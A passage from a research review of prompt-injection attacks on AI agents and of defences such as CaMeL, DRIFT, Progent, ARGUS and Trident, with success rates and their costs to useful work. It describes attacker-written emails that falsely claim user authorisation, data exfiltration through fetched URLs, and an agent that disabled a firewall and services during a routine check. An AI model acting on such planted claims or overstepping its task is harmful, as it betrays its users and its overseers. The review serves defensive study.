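In the experiment closest to the theorem, another language model acted as the attacker. It wrote emails meant to convince the assistant that its user had already authorised a reply, when the user had only asked for something like a summary. The attacker had access to the assistant's instructions, received feedback after each failure and had up to 45 attempts per scenario. It succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The original emails from the paired dataset had succeeded in one of the 150 (0.67%).

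The large number of attempts explains only part of the difference, since the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked on models they weren't written for, in 63.3% of cases with GPT-5.4, 89.3% with GPT-5.2 and 92.6% with Gemini 3 Pro. In one example of its reasoning, the assistant correctly treated the original email's claim as the sender's assertion, but attributed the improved version to the user.

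Another set of attacks was supposed to rely only on arguments about the user's interests. These rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but reached a success rate of 79.0% on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as illustrative because the attacker sometimes broke this rule by claiming that the user had agreed.

The assistant's only tool was for sending email, so it could not check whether the user had authorised anything. In that sense, the test created the indistinguishable pair that the theorem assumes. A plan fixed from the user's request would have stopped every one of these attacks, since a request for a summary doesn't call for sending anything. The trade-off is that it would also have prevented the assistant from sending email when the user really had given permission earlier.

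### Training on context and checking claims

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose training models on pairs of scenarios that look alike but differ in what the user has authorised. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a related method for privacy. It treats contextual integrity as a reasoning task and rewards a model for reasoning correctly about what to disclose, much as developers train models on mathematics.

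*Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that earlier training of this kind substantially reduced improper disclosure without harming task performance, but argues that contextual norms don't account for an opponent who probes for information to use against the agent's user. The theorem suggests a further limit: training could plausibly fix errors on the mixed requests, where the agent had what it needed to decide correctly, but no amount of training can enable it to distinguish two situations that look the same.

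Their other main proposal is for the model to reason about context while a separate layer of software verifies claims against records. Provenance checks do part of this verification, but they can't establish that a claim is true. For the travel refund, the software would need access to the department head's actual approvals.

Once a genuine record of permission is available, some models judge very accurately whether an operation is allowed. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave reviewing models the same operation with different evidence of permission. For instance, a refund is allowed while a delegation is active but forbidden after someone revokes it. Two of the eight reviewers, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, which checks for harmful content, not permission, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

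Real access policies were harder. On 1,215 requests taken from public examples, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 lawful requests. In one case, it missed that submitting an expense gave a person permission to view it. Requiring both models to approve a request removed Qwen's one wrong approval but blocked 171 lawful requests beyond the ten Qwen had refused. Adding checkers evidently does not remove the trade-off between wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

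These results also assume that the evidence is authentic. Jing and colleagues varied who had issued a permission, what it covered and whether it was still valid, but the reviewers never had to work out whether the record was forged.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Others accept that some attacks will deceive the agent and conclude that it shouldn't have the means to do much harm. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

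- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An attacker can steal a user's secrets through an agent that can read the attacker's text, access the secrets and send them out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft. Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model recognising a lie.

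One objection is that attackers can do more than steal data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the third property to include changing the state of a system, such as by making a payment. It advises developers to allow an agent at most two of the three properties in a session, and to require human approval or another reliable check if the task needs all three. An email agent could then read strangers' messages and the user's inbox, but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft.

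Willison welcomed much of this but objected in *New prompt injection papers* that combining untrusted content with the power to change things is unsafe even without private data. Paying the electricity bill meets all three of Meta's conditions, since the agent reads an outsider's document, has access to the user's account and moves money. Under the rule, a person must therefore approve this ordinary task.

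Outside communication can also be hard to shut off completely. Claude's web fetching tool could open only certain addresses, to stop an attacker from sending data out inside a URL. Willison describes how the researcher Ayush Paul found a gap in these rules in 2026 and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it had fetched.

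### Permissions enforced outside the model

A limit is more dependable when ordinary software enforces it, because planted text can't persuade that software to lift the limit. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's browsing to cached web pages and turns off features including agent mode and deep research. The setting reduces the risk of data theft by removing much of what makes an agent useful. OpenAI recommends it for people who handle sensitive data, and acknowledges that text planted in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer.

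*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense meant to sacrifice less useful work. The system, also called Argus but unrelated to the one by Weng and colleagues, works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It compares what the agent's programs do, such as opening a file or a network connection, with the task the user requested. It stops only the offending program and lets the agent look for another way to finish. Across four models, it stopped between 61.1% and 100% of attacks and kept at least 96.8% of useful work. A rate of 61.1% still lets many attacks through, and the system still needs a semantic judgement when the low-level evidence is unclear.

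Permissions have a more basic limit because they usually apply to one action at a time. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Even a list of authorised actions can fail to prevent harm that comes from combining them. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked for a basic security check. It changed the firewall and stopped services, in steps that each seemed justifiable, until the system was unreachable.

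*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A note planted by an attacker leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks normal. Detecting the violation requires connecting the file to the rows it came from and to the user's original restriction.

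### Asking a person

Human approval is the usual fallback when permissions can't determine whether to allow an action, but it works poorly when people have to review too many requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

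The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated check. But the pattern fits other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31, the permission request showed a command without making its effect clear.

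People look more carefully at some requests than others. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that agents should ask less often and about larger decisions. One way to reduce requests is to automatically approve any action inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can affect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% reduction in Claude Code's requests from this method, but notes that it is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

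Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and had each person judge six safe and six unsafe requests:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action and its arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
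| Also the user's restrictions and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last screen shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether organising those facts helped further, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points included zero. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they refused more of the safe ones than with the simplest screen.

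The screen also depends on software that can find the consequence. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer would have received no useful warning about the rest.

A reviewer who sees only what the agent saw faces the same trade-off as the agent. If the travel refund email goes to a clerk who has no other record of the approval, the clerk also has to guess. But the department head knows whether they approved the refund.

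## Do defences against planted commands also stop false claims?

Researchers have tested most defences on planted commands, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that a defence would also stop a false claim. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks in nine test sets along nine dimensions, such as whether the planted text is on the same topic as the user's task. Most of the sets covered only a small part of the range, and all nine together left 13% of the possible pairings of attack properties untested.

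Zhang and colleagues, who devised the refund dispute, ran the most direct test. They tried seven defences against attacks meant to produce the same harmful result but which give the agent different reasons for it.

### The same harm for six reasons

The agent is a company's office assistant in 28 of the 90 cases, maintains an open-source software project in 31, and settles marketplace disputes in the other 31. The attacker is an ordinary participant in each setting, such as a vendor who wants to be included in a meeting.

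Zhang and colleagues used up to three planted texts for each of the six beliefs in a case. This gave 1,343 attacks on a single belief, plus one attack per case that combined several. They ran every attack on five models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), once without a defence and once with each defence, for 7,165 attacked runs per condition. Human annotators agreed with 173 of the 178 automatic scores they checked.

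Without a defence, 17.0% of all attacks succeeded. The rates for single beliefs were:

| Belief targeted | Attack success, all cases | Attack success, 37 cases with a usable attack on every belief |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 15.0% | 9.4% |
| Decision rule | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| Consequences | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| Available actions | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| Reading of an observation | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Current state | 18.6% | 21.8% |

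Attacks on the objective most closely resemble the commands in older tests, but they were not the most effective. The ranking is uncertain, because across all cases only the decision rule differed from the objective with a 95% interval that excluded zero (2.0 to 10.4 percentage points). The first column also averages over different cases for different beliefs, so the second is useful for comparing them. In the second column, the objective ranks last and the current state ranks first.

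The ranking also depends on what the attacker wants to change. When the harm was a discrete value or choice, such as a refund amount, attacks on the objective succeeded 9.4% of the time and false states 23.3%. When the harm was in text the agent wrote, such as an email, attacks on the objective succeeded 22.9% of the time and false states 12.7%.

### How the seven defences did

| Defence | All attacks | Objective | Reading of an observation | Current state | Benign task success |
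|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 12.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | 10.4% | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's isolator | 6.6% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| Full DRIFT | 7.0% | 2.5% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 88.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 13.3% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 12.3% | 78.9% |

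DRIFT's isolator, which masks suspicious instructions in tool results, did best among the defences that left the agent useful. Sandwich also did well, considering that it only repeats the user's request. The tested version of Spotlighting, which puts symbols around outside text, barely helped.

CaMeL had by far the lowest attack success rate, and its rates for the six beliefs were nearly identical. However, its agents completed only 13.3% of honest tasks. Failing that often would itself reduce attack success, because the agents would seldom get as far as issuing a refund, whether right or wrong. If CaMeL had reduced attacks only in proportion to the honest tasks it prevented, about 2.4% of attacks would have succeeded. The actual rate was 1.3%, which suggests some real protection. This comparison is rough because an agent can fail the user's task and still do what the attacker wants.

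In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ARGUS prevented about 42% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, far below the roughly 87% that its developers, Weng and colleagues, found on AgentLure. It also beat DRIFT on AgentLure but lost to it here. The results aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and Zhang and colleagues had to adapt ARGUS to their own agent. ARGUS may also be less suited to these attacks. Weng and colleagues built it on the premise that an injected instruction breaks the chain of reasons leading from the request to the action, but a plausible statement about what an order record leaves out may fit into that chain without any visible break.

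### Filters miss false states and readings

The isolator reduced the success of attacks on the objective by 84%, but it reduced the success of false states by only 35% and of false readings of an observation by only 23%.

Records of what the isolator removed explain most of this. In tests with GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78–85% of attacks on the objective, but only 26–34% of false states and readings. Those it missed worked about as well as without a defence. GLM-5 followed 14.4% of them, compared with 10.7% when undefended, and Sonnet 4.5 followed 10.7%, compared with 13.3%.

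This is unsurprising because the isolator checks for instructions that conflict with the user's request, and a false claim about something the order record omits is not an instruction.

The gap might still have come from careless wording, for instance if the attacks on the objective were simply written more crudely. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had the attacks rewritten for up to three rounds to get past a separate detector, which saw the email or review containing the planted text but not the user's request. They then ran the new versions against the isolator with four of the models:

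| Belief targeted | Caught by the separate detector, before and after rewriting | Attack success with DRIFT's isolator, before and after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 98.9% → 74.3% | 1.7% → 2.4% |
| Reading of an observation | 80.9% → 44.3% | 9.3% → 6.1% |
| Current state | 66.3% → 31.9% | 12.2% → 9.8% |

Rewriting made every kind of attack harder for the detector to catch, but attacks on the objective were still the easiest to catch and the least likely to succeed, so the wording doesn't explain the whole gap. False states and readings succeeded slightly less often after rewriting, perhaps because the subtler versions were less persuasive. The rewriting targeted the separate detector, not the isolator, so the test doesn't show how well the isolator would withstand an attacker trying to evade it.

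### Action checks approve the corrupted call

Progent and the plan-checking part of DRIFT have a different weakness. In attacks on each of the six beliefs, the corrupted call uses a tool that the task needs, often with a value that the request didn't specify.

Zhang and colleagues counted how many corrupted calls by GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each defence blocked. Full DRIFT blocked 3 of the 57 that the two models proposed, and Progent blocked 8 of 116. The highest block rate for any combination of model and defence was 9.7% (3 of 31 calls). All 11 blocks came from rules about the calls' arguments, and none came from checks on whether the tool was allowed or belonged in the plan.

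Adding DRIFT's plan and checklist to its isolator therefore gave no extra protection against these attacks, while success on benign tasks fell from 98.0% to 88.9%. Progent did slightly better than no defence, but the difference is within the margin of error. Progent had stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo, where planted commands mostly ask for unrelated actions.

This failure doesn't require a false claim. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacks as commands but moved their goals closer to the user's task. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a recurring payment equal to their usual Spotify charge. A conventional attack tells the agent to change the user's password, while the closer attack tells it to set the payment to 51 instead of 50.

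With three attempts per sample on AgentDojo, conventional attacks succeeded between 1.5% and 5.9% of the time across seven models, while commands to make a related mistake succeeded between 7.5% and 32.4% of the time. The rate rose from 2.3% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 1.5% to 7.5% for Claude Opus 5. The comparison somewhat favours the related-mistake attacks, because they counted as successful once the agent made the matching call, whereas conventional attacks had to change the simulated environment. Some of the mistakes were also minor, such as scheduling a payment one day late. When the goal had to be harmful, the related-mistake attacks succeeded between 2.8% and 12.8% of the time.

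The two experiments suggest that older tests were too easy. Attacks that stay within the user's task are harder for models to resist and for action checks to block, and attacks that make false claims about the situation are harder for filters to find.

### Agents seldom report the manipulation

An agent that resists a false claim doesn't necessarily recognise it as an attack. When Sonnet 4.5 considered planted text and rejected it, it called the text suspicious or manipulative 43.4% of the time, compared with 18.0% for GLM-5. These cases make up about 19% of all the undefended runs that Zhang and colleagues examined for Sonnet 4.5 and about 5% for GLM-5, so an operator relying on the agent's warnings would miss most attempts.

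The Sandwich defence made agents less likely to follow planted text, but also less likely to mention it. Sonnet 4.5 followed planted text in 5.4% of runs with the defence, down from 12.0% without it, while the share of runs in which it made the right decision without mentioning the text rose from 43.4% to 71.0%.

An agent may act on a claim even after recognising that it is doubtful. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments and schedule changes. Each model rated how credible a notice was, then received a user's request to act on it and the tools to do so. Depending on the model, they made the harmful tool call for 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the lowest rate, and the other four were small open models. Because the user had asked for the action, the models may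 have been deferring to the user rather than trusting the notice.

Asking for a rating was itself a mild defence, since harmful calls were 15 percentage points more common on average without it. An explicit warning about misinformation also helped, but it reduced legitimate calls as well as harmful ones. Gemini's harmful calls fell from 29% to 7%, and its legitimate calls fell from 89% to 48%.

### How far the results generalise

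The three settings are simulated, and none of the five models is among the strongest available in late 2026. Each attack ran once per condition. The ranking of beliefs by attack success also varied by setting. Attacks on the objective succeeded more often than false states in the office (19.2% to 10.7%) but less often in the marketplace (8.0% to 17.4%). The isolator, however, let through more false states than attacks on the objective in all three settings.

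Zhang and colleagues tested their own adaptations of the defences, which may perform differently from the originals. This matters most for CaMeL, because they wrote its policies themselves and labelled individual fields in each tool result as trusted or untrusted. The labels gave CaMeL information about which sources to rely on that other defences had to infer. The same choices may have contributed to its very low benign task success.

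Another limitation is that every request makes clear what settles the disputed decision, which makes the agent's job easier than a vague request would. When a system prompt also explained which sources in each setting outranked the others, attack success fell to 8.9% and agents completed 99.3% of honest tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that this prompt may work less well elsewhere because it states the principles they used to build the cases.

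The named source is also always truthful. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) studied what happens when it isn't. Tao and Yin altered the output of data-analysis tools, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop, but left the underlying tables unchanged. Task success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points across three agent frameworks. Running the task again helped if only the first result was false, but if later results could be false too, some agents checked and still adopted the wrong answer.

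### What each view can claim

Separating commands from data gave the best practical result, since the isolator prevented most attacks with almost no effect on honest work. But it wasn't enough, because false states and readings often got through. The experiment left out the published training methods, such as StruQ and SecAlign. Gong and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, which builds on SecAlign, on tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions. Commands unrelated to the task succeeded 3.2% of the time, but commands to make a mistake related to the task succeeded 36.7% of the time.

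For defences that fix the plan early, the results suggest that controlling where values come from works better than controlling the order of steps. CaMeL does both and resisted attacks on every belief, but it also kept the agent from doing most of its work. DRIFT's planned sequence of tools blocked none of the corrupted calls.

The results support the reasoning behind checking actions against evidence better than they support the existing checkers. A corrupted refund differs from a correct one in where the amount came from, so a checker should examine that source. ARGUS does this, and it made attacks on all six beliefs succeed less often, but nearly one in ten still succeeded.

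Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out cases where the agent cannot resolve the conflict, so the successful attacks in their test are mistakes that a better agent could avoid. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether some attacks are impossible to distinguish from honest information.

A more decisive test would run, on the same 90 cases, a defence that checks the source of each argument. Two candidates are Wang and colleagues' AuthGraph and PACT, from *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026). PACT is designed to let a web page supply the body of an email but not its recipient. In small diagnostic tests with perfect records of where each value came from, it blocked every attack and no legitimate calls. But its automatic version identified the origin correctly only 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools. PACT also doesn't check for harmful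 text in arguments that are allowed to contain outside content, so it would probably miss many of the 38 cases where the harm is in something the agent writes.

The test should include each request with and without the sentence that names the deciding source. If a source check stopped false states as reliably as false objectives when the request named the source, and honest tasks still succeeded, that would be strong evidence for checking actions. The version without the sentence would show whether the system can identify the deciding source itself. Counting the corrupted calls that the defence blocked would also help, because a defence could otherwise score well just by preventing the agent from finishing its work.

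## How much useful work do fixed and checked plans cost?

CaMeL's agents completed only 13.3% of benign tasks in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but its developers found that it reduced useful work only slightly on AgentDojo. The results differ partly because the tasks did, and researchers disagree about which tasks are typical.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for fixed plans. Six annotators examined the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shops, forums and other websites. They judged that someone could write a complete program for every task using only the request and a description of the site's functions. For 81% of the tasks, the program would need no language model while it ran. The rest would need one only to interpret text, for example to decide whether a review is negative.

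No agent attempted the tasks, and the annotators assumed that every site offered a complete and trustworthy programming interface. Real interfaces fall far short of this. The one for WebArena's forum supports only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks. Piet and colleagues conclude that missing interfaces are the main obstacle to fixed plans.

In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue that agents often need to replan. Even without an attacker, a retired interface or a missing software package can break a fixed plan, and nobody can list in advance every file an agent will need to debug a program. They think existing benchmarks make fixed plans look more useful than they are, because few of the tasks require replanning.

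The dispute is mostly about how common such tasks are. Piet and colleagues accept that an agent can't plan in advance for a request to complete every action item in the user's email, but they think such requests are too unusual for replanning to be the default.

### Tasks that depend on context

AgentPI, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues published with their survey in February 2026, covers five kinds of context-dependent task:

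- using a tool that the user has named, after checking something first
- filling in an argument, such as half the cost of a team dinner
- choosing a branch, such as transferring money only if the balance exceeds $5,000
- calculating something, such as which client made the largest payment
- following instructions from a source that the user has designated

Each kind has a matching attack, such as a false balance for the conditional transfer. The researchers ran all 200 of the benchmark's samples with GPT-4o-mini. They tested four defences that change the text the model reads (Sandwich, delimiters, paraphrasing and a written warning) and four that restrict or check actions (Tool Filter, Task Shield, MELON and Progent).

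Progent and MELON stopped nearly all attacks that switched tools or abused delegated authority. They did much worse against false arguments, conditions and calculations, where the agent makes a permitted tool call for a bad reason. Progent also reduced the success rate on benign tasks to below 30%. The four text defences left that rate roughly unchanged but added little security.

The text defences also took between 94% and 105% of the undefended agent's time. The costs of the other four varied much more:

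| Defence | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Filter | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% | 274% |
| MELON | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% | 111% |

Progent saved time by refusing tasks early, so its speed is misleading. Evaluations should therefore measure a defence's overhead per completed task. Wang and colleagues also examined the designs of 41 published defences and judged that 34 can't handle context-dependent tasks. However, AgentPI's tests didn't include CaMeL or any other defence that fixes the whole plan in advance.

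### Tasks that change along the way

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in *AgentDyn*. Their benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 attacked cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. All 60 require the agent to change its plan, while by the paper's count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do.

Every task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank may hold a payment over $500 until the agent enters a one-time password that the bank emails. A plan written from a request to pay a bill would not normally include opening the inbox, and a filter that removes commands may remove the bank's notice.

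These are the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is a model in its own right:

| Defence | Benign task success | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Sandwich | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI filter | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard filter | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 filter | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
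| Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. Tool Filter withheld tools that became necessary only later. Progent had trouble setting the right permissions for so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. Prompt Guard 2 did well when there was no attack, but during attacks it discarded whole tool results, including information the agent needed.

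DRIFT, which lets a validator approve changes to the plan, kept more than half of the undefended agent's benign task success. Several of the same researchers built DRIFT but don't present its result as good enough. In its own developers' tests on AgentDyn, AuthGraph lowered benign task success by only about two percentage points, so checking a plan evidently doesn't have to reduce useful work by much.

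Li and colleagues wrote every task to require replanning, so CaMeL's score of zero confirms that it can't do such tasks but doesn't show how often users request them.

### One email under two kinds of plan

*Trident* (2026) gives an example that shows where each kind of plan gets stuck. A user's manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event. The email contains an invoice and a few other requests. The user asks the agent to carry out the requests in the email, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it has finished.

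With a fixed plan, the planner can write steps to find the email, pay the invoice and reply to Jane, but not steps for the other requests, which it has no information about. Even the payment may fail, because a policy on values may reject an account number that comes from the email.

*Trident* lets the planner choose each step as it goes but never shows it the email. A separate model reads the email and answers narrow questions, such as whether it contains an invoice and which of three approved vendors sent it. The planner then looks up that vendor. Another model selected the payment rules before the email was opened. After the lookup, these rules allow one payment of up to $5,000 to the account in the vendor's record, so a planted note with new bank details does not change where the money goes.

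This plan gets stuck if the caterer also requests a small damage fee, because the rules allow only one payment and the user has to approve the extra one. Trident would also pay a false amount if it was below the cap, because no trusted record contains the amount the user owes.

### Replanning within limits

*Trident* tests this design on ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks grouped by how much the request leaves to outside content. In two tasks, the request leaves nothing to outside content. In 22, the content settles a condition or a choice, and in 18 it determines which actions to take. In the last three, the request specifies only where to look, as in "do what this email says".

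The table compares Trident with CaMeL and FIDES, a system that labels data by trustworthiness and hides untrusted values from its planner. All used GPT-4.1:

| System | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success if the user approves everything | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | $0.013 |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% | $0.063 |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | $0.032 |
| FIDES with user approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | $0.038 |
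| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | $0.102 |

With no attack, Trident completed 60.7% of tasks, compared with 7.4% for CaMeL and about 86% for the undefended agent. It therefore recovered most of the work that CaMeL lost, but it cost nearly eight times as much as the undefended agent and took 34 seconds per run on average. It asked the user for approval about once per attacked run. No attack succeeded if the user refused every request that showed the attacker's action, but the studies of human approval suggest that real users would miss some of them.

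Some of CaMeL's failures had causes other than planning too early. It completed 116 of 1,215 runs, counting those with and without attacks. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a legitimate call because the call depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 its quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. The policies had been written for AgentDojo, so policies written for these tasks, such as one that accepts accounts from vendor records, might have prevented some of the failures.

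Trident's gains were also uneven. With Sonnet 4.5, it completed 89.5% of attacked runs on the 27 tasks outside the group of 18. On those 18, where the content determines the actions, it completed only 22% to 41%, depending on the model. FIDES with approvals did better on these 18 tasks with Sonnet 4.5, but it asked the user for approval about twice per run, and its planner often read text derived from untrusted data.

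Trident also limits how much information from untrusted text can reach its planner. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit of a budget, and a choice among three vendors uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the budgets for answers and for error signals are β and σ, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions. The proof is sound, but the bound is loose in practice, since the median run used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for error signals, and 24 bits allow more than 16 million sequences. The budgets were set too high to stop anything in the main tests, so the protection came from hiding the text, enforcing the rules and asking the user.

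Two other designs allow limited changes. *Kaer* (2026), for systems with several agents, accepts a repaired plan only if it satisfies the policies for the task and for each agent, unless the user authorises an exception. *ActGuard* (2026) predicts which tools the agent is likely to need next. If the agent chooses a different one, it checks the choice more closely rather than automatically treating it as a violation.

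### Branches prepared in advance

Writing alternatives into a fixed plan can also make it more flexible. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* uses plans with branches for whatever might appear on a computer's screen, such as a cookie notice. These plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

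The paper reports that the method retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop tasks. That figure counts a task as complete if any of five separate plans succeeds. The first plan succeeded on only 28.4% of the same 109 tasks. Repeated attempts are acceptable when an agent is looking for a menu option, but not when it is sending a payment.

This method used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, which called the planner again at every step, completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many. Preparing branches therefore uses far fewer tokens than replanning at every step, at least in these two implementations.

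More branches also give an attacker more paths to exploit. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that false information on the screen led the branching agent to a harmful result in 87.8% of 74 attacks. Their own system, COBRA, limits in advance which sites each branch may contact and, where it has enough information about the site, which operations and values it may use. It stopped every attack on their benchmark and kept 97% of the success rate on benign tasks. COBRA doesn't check whether the condition for taking a branch is true, so its protection depends on how well the limits match what the user authorised.

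The best result for fixed plans comes from *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the WebArena analysis. The researchers built the missing website interfaces by hand. Their agent, Baya, writes a program before it visits the site. If the program fails, Baya repairs it using restricted error messages that contain no website data.

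Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks. A step-by-step agent completed 55.1% with a browser alone and 66.7% when it could also use website interfaces, so the fixed plan didn't reduce useful work on these tasks. Baya was slower, however, taking 327 seconds per task compared with 87 for the step-by-step agent with interfaces. Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that change the outcome without adding an action, so Baya's protection wouldn't cover the inflated refund.

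### Which tasks each approach can serve now

Fixed plans already work well when the request determines the operations and the software has a documented interface, as when an agent adds the highest-rated headphones under $200 to a shopping cart. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) similarly recommends full plans for structured sites with rigid rules, and step-by-step planning where the next action depends on changing data. Fixed plans can also handle foreseeable variations if they include branches prepared in advance, though first attempts on desktop tasks still often fail.

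Checked plans are a better choice than fixed plans when the agent has to discover a payee, respond to an unexpected verification request or choose between actions based on what it reads. They work best when a trusted record shows what the sensitive values should be. When what the agent reads determines the whole list of actions, current systems either leave much of the work unfinished or rely heavily on the user. On ReplanInject's three "do what this email says" tasks, between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks on Trident succeeded when the user approved everything.

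None of these benchmarks can show how common each kind of task is, because researchers wrote the tasks. A better test would start with a random sample of requests that people have made to deployed agents, with private details removed. For each request, annotators who don't work on any of the defences would record whether a program written from the request and today's interfaces could have completed it. They would need a shared definition, because existing counts for AgentDojo differ. *Trident* cites a count of 20 data-dependent tasks, while Li and colleagues say that six tasks need replanning.

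Researchers could then run a fixed plan, a checked plan and an undefended agent on the same sample with the same model, and report the time, tokens and user approvals per completed task. They should also test an agent that starts with a fixed plan and switches to a checked plan only when the fixed plan fails. If the agent rarely switched, fixed plans would be a sensible default even though they can't handle every task. The sample should include requests that users abandoned or had to rephrase, because people may have stopped asking agents for open-ended work that the agents do badly.

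## Do newer models resist, and do defences survive attackers who adapt?

If models could resist planted text on their own, there would be less reason to accept the lost work and overhead of fixed and checked plans. The newest models resist planted commands much better than those of 2024 and 2025, but a model's score can vary several-fold from one test to another, and most attackers get more than one attempt.

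### Scores in late 2026

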